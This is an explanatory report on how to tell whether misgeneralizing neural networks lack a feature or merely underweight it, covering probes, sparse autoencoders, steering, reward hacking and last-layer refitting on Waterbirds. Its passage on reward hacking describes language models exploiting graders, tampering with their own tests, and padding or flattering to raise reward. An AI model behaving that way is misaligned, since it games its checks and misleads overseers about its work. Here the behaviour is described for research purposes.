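# Routing Changes and Representation Changes in Misgeneralizing Neural Networks

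## What are features and routing, and what does it mean for a model to misgeneralize?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by repeatedly correcting the network on examples. Engineers choose the examples and the procedure, but not what the network learns from them. Sometimes it learns a rule that fits the training examples but gives wrong answers elsewhere. A network that applies such a rule to new situations *misgeneralizes*.

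*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes the standard example, in which image classifiers, networks that assign labels to photographs, label cows correctly on grass but fail when the cow stands on a beach. Cows in training photographs mostly stand on pasture, so grass predicts the label "cow" nearly as well as the animal does. Two networks could make this mistake for different reasons. One encodes the animal among its internal values, but its later stages give that information no weight. The other never formed an internal signal for the animal, because grass was enough to predict the label. The two networks may give identical answers on every photograph. The central question is which of these usually causes such failures, in classifiers and also in game-playing agents and language models.

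### Activations, layers and features

A network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes on a new list. The numbers in the new list are the layer's *activations*. The activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Researchers usually treat a list of d activations as a point in d-dimensional space.

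A *feature* is a property of the input that the network encodes in its activations, such as furriness or the presence of grass. It would be convenient if each feature had its own neuron (a single entry in the list), but individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, therefore define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and also has a causal bearing on it. Most work takes that structure to be a direction. Pictures of cats, in the example of *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), lie far along the directions for furriness and pointed ears, and so end up near one another. In symbols, the activations h for an input x are roughly a sum:

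h(x) ≈ f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + …

Here φ₁ is the fixed direction of the first feature, and the number f₁(x) measures how strongly that feature is present in x. A layer's *representation* is the set of features one can read from its activations. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap a little, but the features then interfere somewhat with each other.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong claim, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong claim is false, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak claim has plenty of support but is hard to refute, and finding a direction for one concept in one layer of one model doesn't guarantee finding one for another concept, layer or model. The idea that features are directions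 is best treated as a working model that suits many concepts but not all.

### How later layers read a feature

A feature affects behaviour only if something downstream responds to it. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, model that response with a *readout vector*, a second list of numbers r chosen so that the dot product r·h(x) comes close to f(x), the strength of the feature. (A dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.)

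The simplest reader is the final linear layer of a classifier, which holds one weight vector w for each label. Substituting the sum above into the label's score gives

w·h(x) ≈ f₁(x)(w·φ₁) + f₂(x)(w·φ₂) + …

Each feature thus contributes the product of how strongly it fires on this input and how well its direction lines up with the label's weights. If w·φ is close to zero for an animal feature, that feature will barely change the score for "cow", even if it fires on every cow in the collection. Language models compute their final scores in much the same way. In the formula that Lee and colleagues give, the model takes the dot product of its last activations with a vector for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

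The computation before that last step is less simple. Current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. What an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless something cancels it, though they may not use it. Some layers are attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. Each attention layer contains attention heads, which compare two positions and compute a score for how much information one should take from the other. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) shows that this score can also be broken down into features. If each position's activations are a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from the position receiving information (the query side) and one from the position supplying it (the key side), plus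 some bias and error terms.

Their test on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku shows how to change the way attention heads respond to a feature without changing the feature itself. The prompt mentions an Aunt Sally and later ends with the word "Aunt", which the model normally completes with "Sally". The heads responsible respond to a feature on the earlier "Sally" that marks the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers removed that feature from only the key side of those heads, which made up between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead. The feature was still in the activations, but the selected heads no longer responded to it.

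*Routing* refers to which inputs activate an existing feature and how strongly later layers act on it. (This differs from routing in mixture-of-experts models, which send tokens to different sub-networks.) A *routing change* alters which inputs activate features or how much later layers use them, but keeps the features themselves the same. In a *representation change*, the network gains or loses a feature. If the network never encoded the intended property, it has a *missing feature*, and reweighting the existing features cannot supply it.

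Identifying a change in a model requires a *reference model* to compare it with, usually the model before *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) uses "routing" in nearly the same sense as this report to describe political censorship in language models, and divides the process into detection, routing and output. The Yi model encodes political content clearly enough for researchers to read it from the activations, yet it censors nothing. According to the paper, training never created the link between detecting and refusing. The three stages are a way of describing the results, though, and nobody has traced them as separate mechanisms.

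### Probes, sparse autoencoders, steering and ablation

To find out whether a network encodes a property, researchers most often train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds on fresh examples, the information is there and a later layer could read it, but the probe doesn't show whether any later layer does. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that the activations of Google's Gemma model separate real entities from invented ones perfectly (an AUC of 1.000, where 0.5 is chance), yet the model still makes things up about the invented ones most of the time.

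A probe can fail to find information that a model does encode. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for whether the stone was "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, reached 99 per cent. The model had encoded the board, but in terms the experimenters had not initially thought to test.

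Unlike a probe, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) can be trained without naming a property in advance. It is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. People or other language models then label each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this makes SAEs good at finding concepts nobody had specified, even though simpler methods have outperformed them at detecting and steering known concepts. But the dictionary is only one possible description of the activations. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of its features reappear when the SAE is retrained with a different random seed. They also describe a feature for words starting with S that can fail to activate on "short" because a more specific feature has absorbed part of its direction.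 So a concept missing from the dictionary is only weak evidence that the network lacks it.

*Steering* and *ablation* change a network's activations to test whether a direction affects behaviour. Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. Ablation removes the component of h along v, replacing h with h − (h·v/‖v‖²)v. If the behaviour shifts as predicted, the direction has some causal influence on it. But steering can work through pathways that the network does not ordinarily use, and a direction that controls behaviour on one set of prompts may do nothing on another. Ablation can instead miss a feature's influence. If the behaviour does not change, the network may have ignored the feature, or it may hold a second copy of the same information elsewhere.

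### Shortcuts, goal misgeneralization and reward hacking

Geirhos and colleagues define a *shortcut* as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails on systematically different data. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other places. Shape is the *core feature*, the property that determines the right answer, and location is a *spurious feature*, one that merely correlated with the right answer in training.

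The best-known medical example from Geirhos and colleagues is a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions on how common pneumonia was there. They write that the network did this without learning much about pneumonia. They may well be right, but the poor scores don't establish this, because a network that encoded signs of disease but gave them too little weight could also have failed in the new hospitals.

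The other two terms come from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent takes actions and training strengthens whatever earns reward. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one, an agent that had always found its coin at the far end of a game level kept running there after the coin had moved. They contrast this with a failure of capability, where the agent gets stuck or acts aimlessly. Under their formal definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it gets low reward in the new environment and its behaviour there is more probable for an agent pursuing some reward than for a mechanism with no aim. This definition concerns only behaviour, so a network can meet it without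 containing a representation of a goal.

In goal misgeneralization, the model learns the wrong goal even though the reward is correct. In the coin example, the agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) emphasizes that a correct specification is not enough to ensure a correct goal. In *reward hacking*, by contrast, the reward itself is flawed, and the model scores highly without doing the intended task. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, call exploiting a badly chosen reward "specification gaming".

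*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cleaning robot. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each, but the robot earns reward only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning only the other two rooms earns 0 and is worth 2. The reward given and the reward intended therefore rank these two options in opposite orders. The paper defines a pair of reward functions as hackable if at least one such reversal exists. This standard is demanding because it counts what could go wrong under optimization, even if it never does.

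In language models, the flaw being exploited is often in a test or a grader. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) studies models that use software tools and exploit weaknesses in the evaluation rather than accomplish the task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes milder forms, such as padding and flattery, which increase the reward when it comes from an imperfect model of human approval. Reinforcement learning may make such exploits more common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites exploit rates of 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero, a variant tuned with reinforcement learning, though this is a single model family.

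One can tell the two failures apart by checking whether the bad behaviour would earn reward. The agent that runs past its coin earns none, whereas a model that tampers with its own tests may earn full reward. Real cases can involve both failures. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that developers may specify a goal imperfectly and then find that what the system learned also generalizes badly.

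### What an auditor should look for

All of these definitions describe a system's behavior and leave open what is inside it, which matters more to anyone who has to find or fix the fault. Suppose the cow classifier does encode the animal. An auditor can then work from a list of known concepts, use a probe to check that "cow" can be read from the model's activations on the beach photographs, and steer or ablate that representation to see whether the label depends on it. If the label doesn't depend on it, the repair may only require refitting the final layer's weights on a modest number of photographs of cows away from grass.

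Masip and colleagues explain this geometrically in their work on why networks forget old tasks when they learn new ones. If a feature keeps its own share of the activation space and only its readout has become misaligned, realigning the readout restores performance. If the feature has faded or merged with its neighbours, later layers cannot recover the lost information. They did not study shortcuts, but the same limit should apply, since a final layer can only reweight the features it receives. If it receives no animal feature, the earlier layers have to learn one through further training on pictures in which the animal, not the grass, determines the correct label.

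If training has created a new feature, an auditor's probes may all come back normal because the relevant concept is not on the auditor's list. The auditor then has to search without naming the concept first, using an SAE or *model diffing*, which compares the internals of two related models to find what training changed. Barez and colleagues warn that even a feature found in only one of the two models needs checking, because fine-tuning can rotate an old feature's direction, and current dictionary methods cannot tell a rotated feature from a new one.

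## How can a routing change be told apart from a representation change?

To compare a network before and after training, pick one layer and divide the network there. The layers up to that point form a function h, which turns an input x into a list of activations. The layers after it form a function g, which turns the activations into an answer. The whole network is then

f(x) = g(h(x))

The activations are again roughly a sum of features. Since f now stands for the whole network, a_k(x) will denote how strongly feature k fires on x, and d_k its direction:

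h(x) ≈ a₁(x)d₁ + a₂(x)d₂ + …

A routing change can occur in either half. In a *firing change*, the directions stay the same but some a_k(x) take new values. For example, a "cow" feature that used to fire on animals might start to fire on empty pasture as well. In a *readout change*, the features fire exactly as before but g responds to them differently. If g is a single linear layer with weights w, the influence of feature k is the product w·d_k, which a readout change alters. For a deeper g, the influence is the derivative of the output with respect to a_k, which can differ from one input to the next.

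A representation change alters which features the model has. Training may add a *new feature*, a direction encoding a property that no linear probe could read from the reference model at that layer. Or the feature for the intended property may be missing, because training erased it or because it never formed.

If what a feature fires on changes enough, it becomes unclear whether the network still has the same feature or has a new one. If a direction once fired on cows and now fires only on grass, it makes more sense to say that the network lost one feature and gained another, even though the direction is the same. The definitions don't specify how much the old and new inputs must overlap for the feature to count as the same.

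The word "encodes" also needs a narrower definition. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, say that a model possesses a capability if a linear readout at some layer gives the right output for every input in a stated domain. The domain matters because, in their example, an 8-bit adder can add only 8-bit numbers. The restriction to linear readouts matters even more. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under reasonable assumptions, arbitrarily flexible maps could match any network to any algorithm. With a flexible enough decoder, hardly anything would count as missing. But calling a feature "present" when a linear readout recovers it relies on a sometimes mistaken assumption about how networks store information.

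### Two networks that give the same answers

Suppose every input has a core feature c and a spurious feature s, each equal to +1 or −1, and the correct label is c. One network encodes both features and computes the score 0.3c + s. Another encodes only s and uses it as the score. Each network answers +1 if its score is positive and −1 if it is negative. In the training data c and s always agree, so both networks answer every training example correctly.

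| c (correct label) | s | Both encoded, weights (0.3, 1.0) | Both encoded, refit to (1, 0) | Only s encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1.3 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.7 (wrong) | +1 | −1 (wrong) |
| −1 | +1 | +0.7 (wrong) | −1 | +1 (wrong) |
| −1 | −1 | −1.3 | −1 | −1 |

When c and s conflict, the two networks make the same mistakes, because a weight of 0.3 on c is too small to override a weight of 1.0 on s. On balanced data, where all four combinations are equally common, each network is right half the time. Their answers therefore cannot be used to tell which one encodes c. Their scores might be, since the network that encodes c is less confident when the features conflict (0.7) than when they agree (1.3), while the other is equally confident throughout. But this difference disappears if the weight on c is exactly zero.

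Refitting the readout distinguishes a routing change from a representation change. If the representation contains both features, new weights of (1, 0) raise accuracy on balanced data from 50 to 100 per cent. If it contains only s, any readout, linear or not, is a function of s. Inputs with the same s then get the same answer whether c is +1 or −1, so accuracy stays at 50 per cent. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) applies this kind of refit to real image classifiers.

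The refit works only with examples where the features disagree. On the original training data c equals s, so the score is (0.3 + 1.0)c, and weights of (1.3, 0) would produce the same scores no matter how much data of that kind was added.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The example suggests tests for a real network that has picked up a fault in training. The table shows the expected result of each test, assuming clean measurements. The feature tested is the one behind the fault in the first three columns of results, and the intended property that the network lacks in the last.

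| Test | Firing change | Readout change | New feature | Missing feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe the reference model | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Fails, unless later training erased the feature |
| Refit the readout on balanced data | Works if other features still separate the inputs | Works | Works if the older features survived | Stays at chance |
| Compare directions before and after | Same direction | Same direction | No match in the reference model | No direction afterwards |
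| Steer the reference model along the direction | Produces the fault | Little effect at ordinary strength | Little effect | No direction to steer along |
| Train briefly on the intended behaviour | Quick recovery | Quick recovery | Quick recovery if the older features survived | Slow recovery |

No single test separates all four cases. Refitting identifies a missing feature, and probing the reference model identifies a new one. Steering the reference model distinguishes a firing change from a readout change. Suppose the reference model weighted c and s by (1, 0) and training shifted the weights to (0.3, 1.0). Adding the direction of s to the reference model's activations does not change its score, even though the model encodes s. So a failure to steer the reference model does not prove that training created a new feature.

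Relearning speed is the least direct of these tests. Jain and colleagues argue that if a model recovers an old behaviour within a few steps of further training, the earlier fine-tuning did not meaningfully alter the underlying capability. This is reasonable, but we can only judge whether the recovery is quick by comparing it with, for example, a network that never had the ability and trains on the same examples.

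### Changing the coordinates

One objection is that the division of labour between h and g is arbitrary. Take any invertible matrix A, multiply the activations by it, and have the later layers start by undoing the multiplication. The new halves are h′(x) = Ah(x) and g′(z) = g(A⁻¹z), and so

g′(h′(x)) = g(A⁻¹Ah(x)) = g(h(x))

Both halves have changed, but the network gives the same output for every input.

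In the example above, let c have the direction (1, 0) and s the direction (0, 1). Suppose A leaves (1, 0) unchanged and sends (0, 1) to (1, 1). This turns the direction of s by 45 degrees, so the cosine similarity between its old and new directions (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) is 0.71. To keep the scores unchanged, the readout weights must change from (0.3, 1.0) to (0.3, 0.7). Someone comparing the two networks number by number would report a rotated feature and a weaker readout. But the influence of s is the dot product of its new direction and the new weights, which is still 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0.

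Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that such comparisons go wrong because researchers often treat steering vectors and probe weights as interchangeable. Researchers store both as lists of d numbers, but they are different kinds of object. A change of coordinates A turns a steering vector v into Av and a probe's weights w into A⁻ᵀw, the inverse transpose of A applied to w, so that their dot product stays the same. Yao et al. therefore ask researchers to state which transformations they regard as mere redescription, what type of object they are measuring, how they obtain it and what they claim about it.

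This affects some rows of the table more than others. Cosine similarity depends on A, but whether a linear readout can recover a property does not, and neither does the best accuracy a refit can reach. Most practical probes depend on A to some degree, because they penalize large weights and the size of the weights depends on the coordinates.

The choice of A is usually more restricted in real networks than in the objection. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For networks built from these units, *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) lists two well-known operations that preserve the function: reordering the neurons in a layer, and multiplying a neuron's outgoing weights by a positive number while dividing its incoming weights by the same number. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that, for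 networks meeting certain conditions, two generic settings of the weights compute the same function only if these operations turn one into the other.

Some vectors in a language model can be transformed more freely without changing its output. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the output probabilities stay the same if an invertible matrix is applied to the token vectors and its inverse transpose to the context vectors. Yao and colleagues find that, similarly, any invertible transformation of the queries in a standard attention head can be cancelled by a matching transformation of the keys. Angles measured in query or key space therefore give no information about the model's behaviour. This transformation doesn't change the residual stream, so it doesn't prevent comparing directions there.

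Features are also easier to compare between a fine-tuned model and its reference model. Fine-tuning starts from the reference model's weights and usually moves them in small steps, so the two models are likely to share most of their coordinates. Networks trained from separate random initializations have no such link, so a low cosine similarity between their features means very little.

### Changing the dictionary

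A similar problem arises when researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to list a model's features, because the features it finds depend partly on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30 per cent of their features. If researchers train one SAE on the reference model and another on the fine-tuned model, they should expect most features to look "new" even if fine-tuning changed nothing.

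Dictionary size can also determine whether a feature counts as new or as a mixture of old ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), features from a larger dictionary were often combinations of features from a smaller one.

Dictionaries can still help track change. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations. The unstable features lie within subspaces that do reappear, which suggests that each SAE often divides the same subspace differently. Comparing whole subspaces should therefore be safer than comparing individual features.

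A more direct remedy is to use one dictionary for both models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this by training a single SAE on activations pooled from a base model and its later checkpoints. Each d_k then stays fixed, and a feature counts as new if a_k(x) is zero on every tested input in the reference model but positive in a later checkpoint. The result still depends on which inputs were tested, because a feature that seems new on mathematics problems may already have been active on poetry in the reference model.

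### Changing the layer

The verdict can also depend on where one divides the network. Consider the product c·s, which is +1 when the two features agree and −1 when they disagree. No linear readout of c and s can compute it. The best it can do is get three of the four combinations right, or 75 per cent on balanced data. But two ReLU units can compute it, because

ReLU(c + s) + ReLU(−c − s) − 1 = c·s

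Suppose training changes only the weights that feed those two units, which previously received c alone and now receive c + s and −(c + s). This is a readout change at the earlier layer, because c and s are unchanged there and later layers weigh them differently. It is also a representation change at the next layer, because a linear probe there can now recover a property that it could not recover before.

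At the extremes, the choice of layer alone determines the answer. If the network is divided before the first layer, h does nothing and every change is a change in g. Dividing it after the last layer leaves g with nothing to do, so every change is a change in h. A claim that fine-tuning "only rerouted" a model is therefore incomplete without the layer at which the network was divided.

It is best to choose the layer in advance, based on the purpose of the test. An engineer who plans to refit only the final layer should test the activations that feed it, because the refitted layer will have no other input. Someone who wants to know whether the network forms a property anywhere should probe every layer and report the earliest one at which the probe succeeds. The definition from Jain and colleagues fits this second approach, since it requires only that the property be readable from some layer.

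A probe may also succeed on a combination such as c·s that the network has never used. The forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* discusses language models in which linear probes can apparently recover the exclusive-or of two unrelated features, which is c·s in different notation. One commenter suggests that the model need not compute the combination. It may encode c slightly differently when s is present, because the two features compete for the same attention heads, and with thousands of dimensions a probe can pick up that small, systematic difference. Another commenter, using a different model, reached over 90 per cent accuracy on the individual features but at most 75 per cent on the combination, which is no better than a linear readout can do from the individual features alone.

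### Present is not the same as used

A probe can also fit its training data without detecting anything the network represents. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* trained probes on 48 prompts, using activations with about 4,000 dimensions. With so few prompts and so many dimensions, a probe could perfectly fit the true labels, which marked prompts as politically sensitive or harmless, but it could also perfectly fit randomly shuffled labels. On held-out prompts, accuracy was about 50 per cent with shuffled labels and between 73 and 100 per cent with true labels, depending on the model. Only the held-out result is evidence that the model encodes the topic.

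Even then, the model may not use what the probe finds. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, points out that researchers use "represents" for anything from a weak correlation with a feature to a signal that controls behaviour.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features a truth probe relies on with the features that affect the model's answers in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model judged factual statements under an instruction to answer falsely. The researchers broke the weights of an existing truth probe down into SAE features, then ranked the features by how much the probe relied on them and, separately, by how much they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 100 features on each list had only 12 in common. Ablating features that ranked high on both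 lists flipped up to 27 per cent of the model's answers. Ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 per cent, and ablating random features flipped 1 per cent. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap was smaller. Features high on both lists flipped 12.2 per cent of answers and probe-only features flipped 8.5 per cent, so the probe-only features did have some effect on the model's answers.

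Activations can also affect a network's answer even where probes cannot accurately decode the relevant information from them. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, after training it to count black shapes. They used *activation patching*, which replaces some of the network's activations on one input with those from another. In the middle layers, probes on a patch containing a shape could not recover the total count accurately, but copying such a patch's activations from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the network's answer from one to two. In the final layers, the probes exceeded 90 per cent accuracy, but copying the patch had no effect. This is less surprising given that the classifier takes its answer from a separate summary token, and little processing remains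 at that stage to carry information from the patches to that token.

A routing explanation can still be correct, since a readout change can leave the core feature encoded but unused. A held-out probe and a successful refit are the right evidence for that claim. The claim that some other feature is driving the fault needs a causal test. For example, an auditor who finds that a "flattery" feature is readable from a misbehaving model still has to ablate it and see whether the misbehaviour goes away.

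### Steering along a path the network does not use

Causal tests also have a weakness. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show it in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that has three hidden units and copies its input to its output. For an input x, the hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and the output weights are (0, 2, 1). Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second is *dormant*, meaning it could affect the output but never varies.

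When the network runs on x = 1, its activations are (1, 0, 1). Patching in the value from x = 3 only along the diagonal between the first two units changes the activations to (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 2·1 + 1·1 = 3, the same as for x = 3. This makes the diagonal direction appear to encode the input, but the patch didn't change the third unit, which normally determines the output. Instead, it used the variation in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second unit.

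Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. When an unfinished sentence says that Mary and John went to a store and John gave a bottle of milk to someone, the model completes it with "Mary". The researchers searched one layer for a direction that would make the model prefer "John". Patching along that direction reduced the model's preference for "Mary" by 46.7 per cent, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8 per cent. After they removed the part of the direction with no connection to the output, patching reduced the preference by only 13.5 per cent.

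If patching one direction has a larger effect than patching everything at its site, that is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove an illusion. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the direction Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine also had this larger effect. It also reports a reply by Wu and colleagues that effects of the suspect kind can still be meaningful. Which direction counts as genuine also depends on the choice of coordinates. In the three-unit network, a rotation of the hidden layer would make the diagonal direction the genuine one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that in a real language model such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

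*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls a unit, direction or circuit a *hidden pathway* if it is inactive on natural inputs and affects behaviour only under an intervention. To test whether researchers could detect hidden pathways, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted them in four language models and kept them inactive on every test prompt. The obvious check failed, which was to measure how far an intervention pushes the activations from their normal values. On a task about the gender of pronouns, two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying the interventions that had worked through a planted pathway.

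Their own method limits later neurons to the range of values they take on ordinary prompts and measures how much of the effect disappears. It worked well when the pathway drove individual neurons outside that range (an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00), but became unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on out-of-range activity. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did on a grammar task, but only when the researchers searched for a direction automatically and excluded the genuine one. These results suggest that the danger is greatest for directions optimized to produce an effect.

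Steering the reference model into a fault therefore shows only that such a path exists. To show that training used it, researchers should also ablate the direction in the trained model, check that the fault weakens, and confirm that the trained model reaches similar values of a_k(x) without steering. Failed steering is just as hard to interpret. Du and colleagues found a set of features that their trained model needed for arithmetic, but activating the same features in the base model recovered only about 0.06 of a 0.34 gain in accuracy.

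### Networks without a reference model

Most of these tests need a reference model. An agent that learned a game from scratch has no natural one, because it started as a network with random weights. Compared with that network, everything the agent has learned is a representation change, so the label doesn't help explain why the agent misgeneralizes.

Researchers could instead compare the finished network with a checkpoint from the middle of training, but the answer would then depend on which checkpoint they picked. Suppose an agent first learns to recognize walls, then coins, and finally learns to run to the end of the level. The finished agent has gained a feature compared with a checkpoint from before it learned about coins, but it may differ from a later checkpoint only in routing.

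For such agents, it is more useful to test whether the finished network represents the intended feature than to compare the network over time. In the coin game, this means collecting levels where the coin isn't at the end, fitting a linear readout of the coin's position on some of them, and testing it on the rest. If the readout can recover the position, the agent has the information but acts on something else, so the failure is one of routing. If it can't, the feature is probably missing. Kirichenko and colleagues apply a similar test to small image classifiers trained from random weights, fitting a new linear classifier to their activations on balanced images.

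It is easier to show that a network represents a feature than to show that it doesn't. One successful readout on held-out levels is enough to show that the agent represents the coin's position. A failed readout may only mean that the researchers looked in the wrong layer or described the position in the wrong terms, as happened with "black" and "white" stones in the Othello model. The claim that the feature is missing is convincing only if readouts fail at every layer and for several descriptions of the coin's position, and the agent is also slow to learn the intended behaviour from levels where the coin has moved.

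## Do image classifiers that take shortcuts still see the right feature?

Image classifiers suit the refit test because researchers can control how often the core and spurious features agree in the images. In most of these experiments the refit works, so the network had encoded the core feature but given it too little weight. The refit fails mainly when the shortcut always predicts the label in training, when the shortcut is much simpler than the core feature, or when the labels are noisy.

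### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The standard test is Waterbirds, a set of pictures that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The network has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training pictures the background matches the bird 95 per cent of the time:

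| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of these 4,795 pictures, or 95 per cent, and wrong on every picture in the two small groups. Average accuracy would hide this fault, so researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, in the ordinary way. It averaged 97.3 per cent on new pictures but only 60.0 per cent in its worst group. It had classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so it had apparently memorized the exceptions.

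Kirichenko and colleagues started, as most work on Waterbirds does, from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained it further on pictures in which bird and background always matched, and its worst-group accuracy was 38.4 per cent. When they tested the same network on the same kinds of birds against a plain grey background, with no further training, its worst-group accuracy was 94 per cent. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5 per cent. The first network could therefore recognize the birds nearly as well as the second, but the background influenced its predictions more than the birds did.

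The network's scores also support this. Its score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much like the weighted sum in the two-feature example. When the task was to name the background and the bird was the shortcut, worst-group accuracy was 36.1 per cent on whole pictures and 92.7 per cent on backgrounds without birds, so such networks are not simply biased toward backgrounds.

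### Deep Feature Reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues call their version of the refit *Deep Feature Reweighting* (DFR):

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the unbalanced pictures.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others. Run a separate set of labelled pictures through the frozen layers and record the activations h(x) that come out.
3. Balance the separate set by keeping every picture from its smallest group and drawing equally many at random from each other group.
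4. Fit a new last layer to the balanced activations by logistic regression. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, this means choosing the weights w that minimize the average of log(1 + exp(−y w·h(x))) plus a penalty μ‖w‖₁. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and drives the weights of unhelpful activations to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws, and average the weights.

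The table gives worst-group accuracy on four benchmarks. CelebA asks whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the other two are text tasks for BERT, an early language model. The last column shows *group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimization), the method for which Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds. It trains the whole network to minimize the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss:

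minimize over θ: max over groups g of E_g[loss(θ)]

Here θ stands for all the network's weights, and E_g is the average over group g.

| Benchmark | Spurious feature | Ordinary training | After DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

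Refitting one layer did about as well as retraining everything, except on MultiNLI. But average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent once the network stopped using a clue that is usually right.

Two further checks by Kirichenko and colleagues support the view that the readout is at fault. In the first, they left the exceptions out of the first stage and used them only for the refit. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 31.9 to 89.9 per cent on Waterbirds and from 21.7 to 89.0 per cent on CelebA. In the second, they retrained more of the network on the small balanced set. On Waterbirds, retraining the last block of layers gave 90.7 per cent, slightly worse than retraining the last layer alone, and retraining every layer from scratch gave 35.6 per cent. The balanced set is large enough to reweight existing features but far too small to learn them from scratch.

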